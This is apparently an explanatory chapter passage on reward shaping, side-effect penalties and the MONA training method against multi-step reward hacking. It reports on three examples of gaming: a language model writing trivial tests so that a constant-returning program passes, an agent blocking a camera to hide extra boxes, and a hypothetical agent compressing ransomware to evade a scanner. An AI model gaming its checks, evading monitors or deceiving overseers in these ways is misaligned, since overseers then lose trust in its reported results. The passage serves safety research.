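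Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This applies to the bicycle example and to one-time points for milestones such as those in Crafter, which an agent keeps whether or not it goes on to anything more important.

A good potential speeds up learning. In the shelter example from the discussion of late rewards, building was worth 3.14 and sleeping in the open 1.83. If the potential of every state were its true value, the shaped values of the two choices at dusk would be 0 and −1.31. On average, the agent would get the whole difference at once instead of having to wait for the prize. This is an idealized case, because a designer who already knew all the true values would not need to train the agent.

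Rough guesses can still help. Klassen describes a test on a grid where the agent must pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of subgoals completed and *t* a rough estimate of the length of the trip. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of *t*, so picking one up earns a bonus, although the original reward pays nothing for flags. The 1999 paper reports that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time. The bonus for crossing a laser that Molinghen and Lenaerts added on their smaller map also had this form, so it did not change which policy was best.

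The guarantee doesn't cover what an agent has learned when training stops early. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that a potential's usefulness depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the environment's own rewards. They show that adding a constant to every potential can make shaping more effective without changing the designer's preferences among states. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, raising every potential by 10 lowers the bonus for an ordinary step by 0.1. Actions the agent has already tried then look slightly worse than untried ones, which encourages it to explore.

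### What shaping cannot repair

Potential-based reward shaping does not change which policy is optimal. If an unwanted strategy is optimal under the original reward, it will remain optimal for any choice of potential.

Suppose a designer tries to discourage the Craftax agents that walked into lava by assigning a potential of 2 to every state in which the player is alive and 0 to death. Dying then loses the agent 2 points, but at a discount factor of 0.99, each step the player stays alive also loses it 0.02. These losses, once discounted, always add up to 2 however long the player lives, so dying early is exactly as attractive as before.

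Naderi and colleagues' penalty for dying worked because it did not cancel out, so it changed which policy was best, a change that was needed under the original reward. A designer should therefore first ask whether the best policy under the original reward would be acceptable, and only then look for a potential that helps the agent find it. That question may be hard to answer in a complicated environment, since nobody has found the best policy yet.

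### Charging for side effects

Another approach keeps the reward for the outcome and subtracts a charge for whatever else the agent changes along the way. In general form, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, d(s', b)$$

where *b* is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, *d* measures how far the new state is from it, and λ sets the price. The usual example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase stands on the shortest route. Nobody thought to mention vases in the reward, but breaking one is a change, so the robot pays for it.

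Much depends on the measure. Counting altered cells in Crafter would charge for a shelter as well as for pointless digging. Turner's thesis on power-seeking develops a subtler measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer picks a set of *n* other goals, which may be random, and compares how well the agent could pursue each of them after the action with how well it could after doing nothing (∅):

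$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Breaking the vase makes the agent less able to pursue some goals, so it incurs a penalty. Because the formula takes absolute differences, the agent also incurs a penalty when an action makes it much better at pursuing other goals. The penalty therefore discourages gathering resources or control, which directly addresses the convergent strategies discussed above.

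Such penalties don't discourage strategies that disturb nothing. The circling bicycle kept returning to where it had been, so a penalty on change would hardly have affected it. A program that passes its tests by returning a fixed answer also leaves its surroundings alone. In both cases the agent hasn't done the job, and a penalty on side effects doesn't measure that.

The choice of baseline for an impact penalty also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing changes that other people are making on purpose. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, the comparison makes little sense for an agent already driving a car, because doing nothing is then the most destructive option. The size of the penalty is also a guess. If it is too small, the agent will still use an exploit that earns more than the penalty takes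 away, and if it is too large, the agent will do nothing useful.

### Hacks that take more than one step

Designers must anticipate promising states to write potentials, and kinds of damage to write side-effect penalties. More commonly, developers wait until an agent misbehaves and then change the reward, which requires them to notice the misbehavior. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a training method intended to work even if the misbehavior would go unnoticed.

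They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the kind that can result from leaked answers, the agent needs at least two steps of an undesired strategy to get the high return, and none of them is enough alone. A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it can react to.

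Multi-step hacks are more worrying than single-step ones for three reasons. There are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions. An early step can tamper with whatever evaluates the later ones. A long sequence can also take the agent into situations that people do not understand, where they have little to rely on except the reward.

As with other emergent strategies, the early steps of such a hack become worth taking only because training credits them with a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing that credit.

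### Two objectives side by side

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action with the highest expected return:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r(s_i,a) + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, and its objective has no sum over the future:

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; \big[r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\big]$$

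The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is approval from an *overseer*, a person or program that estimates how much the action will help later.

Without the approval term, the agent would have a discount factor of zero. It would never wall off a cave at dusk, because the wall earns no reward at that step. With the approval term, the agent builds the wall if the overseer can see that walls are useful at night. Training therefore rewards foresight only through the overseer's judgement, not through what later happens in the game.

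To train a neural network this way, developers record episodes as usual, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply an ordinary policy-gradient update. The method needs no new learning algorithm, but someone or something must supply the approval.

The approval resembles a potential, and Farquhar and colleagues call it a kind of reward shaping, but its effect is nearly the opposite. A potential cancels out over the episode, so the original reward still determines which behavior is best. Under MONA, the approval doesn't cancel out, because the agent never adds up rewards over the episode. If the action the overseer prefers differs from the one that would lead to the most eventual reward, the agent is trained to take the overseer's.

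How well such an agent can do depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If the approval instead comes from the values of an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from every state. The second proof uses the standard result that choosing the best action now, assuming the expert will take over afterwards, is never worse than following the expert throughout. So in principle a MONA agent can surpass its overseer, which an agent trained to imitate the overseer can't be expected to do.

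### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. They use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2021) that an agent has a *control incentive* on something if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward included in its objective.

For an ordinary agent, such paths run from its action at step *i* through the present state and each later state to every later reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward up to the end of the episode. For a MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the approval at step *i* count, so it has a control incentive only on those two and on the immediate result of its action.

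The proof takes a few lines given the diagram. In practice, the result means that training gives the agent no reason to disable a camera now so that it can cheat later, even if the agent could work out how.

The theorem has two gaps. The agent can still gain by influencing the approval, so it has a reason to make its actions look better than they are. The theorem also covers only what the objective rewards, and a trained network may do something else. An agent may have learned to cheat in earlier training, or may stumble on the first half of a hack because that half looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, not to prevent them all.

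### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, the agent partly controls its own evaluation. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a small programming problem in ordinary language. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. In the second step, it writes a program, which the experimenters run on those tests.

Leaving out some minor penalties for bad formatting, the two rewards add up to

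$$0.1\,q \;+\; p \;-\; 0.002\,c$$

where *q* is a rating of the tests between 0 and 1, *p* is the share of the tests that the program passes, and *c* is the length of the program in characters. A second copy of the language model rates each test for whether its input is valid and its output correct. Nobody asks it whether the tests cover the problem.

An easy test can be valid and correct, so the model can keep *q* high with trivial tests and then get a high *p* with a program that solves almost nothing. This works only if the model does both, because a bad program fails good tests and trivial tests are harmless if the program is good.

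Farquhar and colleagues trained the model both ways on 649 problems, with ten runs of each method, and held back 500 problems for evaluation. They prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already good at such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs. But when the task was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was openly cheating. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later, its programs mostly returned a constant value.

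The length penalty made this slightly worse. Calling Python's built-in sorting function takes only eight characters more than returning the list as it is. But those eight characters lower the score by 0.016 points, and with such tests, sorting the list earns no points in return.

The MONA agent called the sorting function. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Farquhar and colleagues show these results as curves and give few exact figures. Both agents tried the multi-step hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

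The two agents received the same rewards for the same behaviour, but only ordinary training let the second reward influence the first step, so the comparison is a clean test of the theorem. It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. Filan (2025) discussed this with David Lindner, who worked on the experiment, in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Filan pointed out that a trivial test should get the same rating as a thorough one and is easier to write.

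Lindner said that if the ratings were equal, training would not push the model away from its initial habits, and the model did not start out writing trivial tests. He thought it more likely that the model wrote fuller tests because the rater, whose instructions covered only validity and correctness, probably scored them higher. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to cheat, but the model may have written good tests largely because the rater was slightly biased towards them. Lindner regards this bias as realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests strange without being able to say what was wrong with them.

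### An agent that blocks the camera

The second experiment uses a longer task and a much simpler agent. On a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole in the corner and loses 0.01 per step. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode early if it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. However, the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected.

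Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps, blocking the camera takes 30, and each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward. The intended route then earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and blocking the camera earns 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so an ordinary agent that looks far enough ahead should block the camera. The designers' true preferences, which the agent never sees, assign 1 point to the first box and −1 to the second, so blocking the camera is worth 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3 to them.

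Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policy under the true preferences and used its values as the approval. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, it learned to block the camera from more starting positions. They also added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without any hacking.

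The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the researchers' released data, then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent would end up doing the task as intended and one to predict whether it would hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

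| | Blocks the camera and hacks | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the settings had only one run. The agent failed at nearly everything, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the harder hack. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one, and Heath says either result would be informative.

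The overseer in the second row's experiment had the correct values for every state. The experiment therefore shows that one-step optimisation follows good approval and ignores the hack, but not how to get good approval for a task that the designers don't already know how to solve.

MONA might have helped by keeping the agent from discovering the hack or by no longer rewarding it. To find out which, Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the behaviour and taught the intended one in about as many steps as it took from scratch. Since this agent had already discovered the hack, MONA must have worked by changing the incentives.

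They also built a version with four semi-transparent boxes, in which the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead the agent could optimise without learning to hack. A longer horizon is safe as long as the shortest hack is longer than the horizon, but nobody knows how long the shortest hack is for a real task.

### Good strategies that nobody can foresee

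MONA gives up every strategy whose value the overseer can't see in advance, including some excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think the move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts the example. Lee thought hard about the move when he saw it, and the commentators called it unusual but did not dismiss it. Some of the new openings Go programs found are more surprising, but even these often make sense to people about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. An overseer who could play a position forward a little might approve of most of them.

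The disagreement depends on how much easier it is to judge a strategy than to invent one. Lindner says he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea he would not have had himself. If this is generally true, approval could train agents to perform well beyond their overseers' ability. Filan suggested testing this directly by training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as its approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. The test would measure how much performance is lost by training on approval, for which the only evidence so far is anecdotal, and it could use existing open-source versions of AlphaGo.

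The designer also has to choose the size of a step. Lindner would use the largest step within which the model can't do irreversible harm. For an agent doing research, that might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. MONA doesn't protect against hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes used such a hack, writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The experimenters relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

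### How much should the overseer know about the outcome?

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Suppose the overseer in the camera game scores each push by letting the agent finish the episode and reading off the reward. Pushing a box in front of the camera would then score very well, because the approval would include the later reward, and the agent would learn to do it even though it optimises only one step ahead.

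Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways an overseer could judge an action roughly by safety. The most cautious overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less cautious one asks whether the action seems useful given that the agent will continue the task, and they expect this version to be right most often. Overseers could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, or run a simulation. The least cautious option is to play out the real episode and use its return, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

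More knowledge can thus make an overseer worse. The dangerous overseer Filan describes correctly foresees that a step will lead to high reward, but doesn't see that the reward will come from cheating. An overseer who couldn't foresee the reward wouldn't approve the step, and one who also foresaw the cheating would reject it. Lindner thinks a person who imagines the consequences would rarely foresee the reward and miss the cheating, but he agrees that this could happen in a prediction market, because traders are paid to forecast the result and not to object to it.

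Filan also raises an argument that Richard Ngo made in 2020 against short-sighted training in general. An agent that plans ahead could choose each action to appeal to an overseer who imagines its outcome, and could deceive the overseer in the process. Lindner accepts that such a policy might score as well as any other. He replies that training improves a policy gradually, and that early versions of this one would usually look odd and earn less approval. That seems right for an agent that begins without such plans. It's less reassuring for a model that already has them, and a language model trained on text about deceiving evaluators may be closer to that case than a policy that starts from random weights.

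Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring, rather than MONA, for current systems. They intend MONA for agents so capable that people can no longer count on noticing what went wrong. In 2025, Lindner mainly wanted follow-up work to include a realistic test that tries to build the best possible agent for a real task and compares the two ways of training it. Heath's extension still uses the small grid.

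### Rewards for steps or rewards for outcomes?

Developers of language models face a similar choice. They can reward only the final result or also reward individual steps, a practice called *process supervision*.

The reasons for rewarding outcomes rather than intermediate steps are mostly practical. A fixed rule can often score the result, so nobody has to label thousands of steps. The model also remains free to find methods that its developers would not have thought to reward. A learned judge of steps would give the model one more thing to exploit. DeepSeek's developers tried such a judge while working on R1. They reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check automatically, and that the judge encouraged reward hacking.

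Rewarding individual steps helps with credit assignment and can catch a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step rewards with outcome rewards on school maths problems. The two methods led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome rewards needed less labelling, but models needed feedback on their steps, or a trained model's imitation of that feedback, to reason correctly. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used judges to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. A judge trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. The model writing the solutions wasn't being trained against the judge, so this result doesn't show whether the judge would stay accurate during such training.

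Neither advantage means that step rewards prevent multi-step hacking. Lindner notes that some researchers once used "process supervision" for something very close to MONA, but that the term now usually means rewarding each step and still optimising the sum. The ordinary agent in the programming experiment was trained this way, with one reward for the quality of its tests and another for its program. It learned to write tests that satisfied the rater and also made the program's job trivial. Optimising the sum rewards an agent for finding a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, whether or not that reward is deserved.

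Step rewards can even make things worse by teaching the model to hide what it is doing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to earn money with a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending out ransomware. A scanner for malicious code would catch it. But if the developers penalise the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. Lindner similarly worries that if a model is rewarded for reasoning that looks good, the bad reasoning might disappear from the text while the behaviour continues.

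Some training already resembles MONA. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies, they typically optimise one reply at a time, so the model has little incentive to set up a later conversation. Training agents on long tasks with a single outcome reward is moving in the opposite direction, towards long horizons and results that the agent can influence. Such an agent can learn to exploit gaps in tests like those that Ivison and colleagues found.

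The risk of rewarding only the outcome depends on who controls the check. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however strange, so rewarding the outcome carries little risk there, and forbidding strange routes would lose much of the benefit. When an agent writes its own tests or can edit the files that determine its score, a designer should first try to remove that control, for example by using tests the agent can't see. Approving each step is most useful where no independent check exists, as in open-ended research or the design of a large program, but overseers are also least sure what a good step looks like in those tasks.
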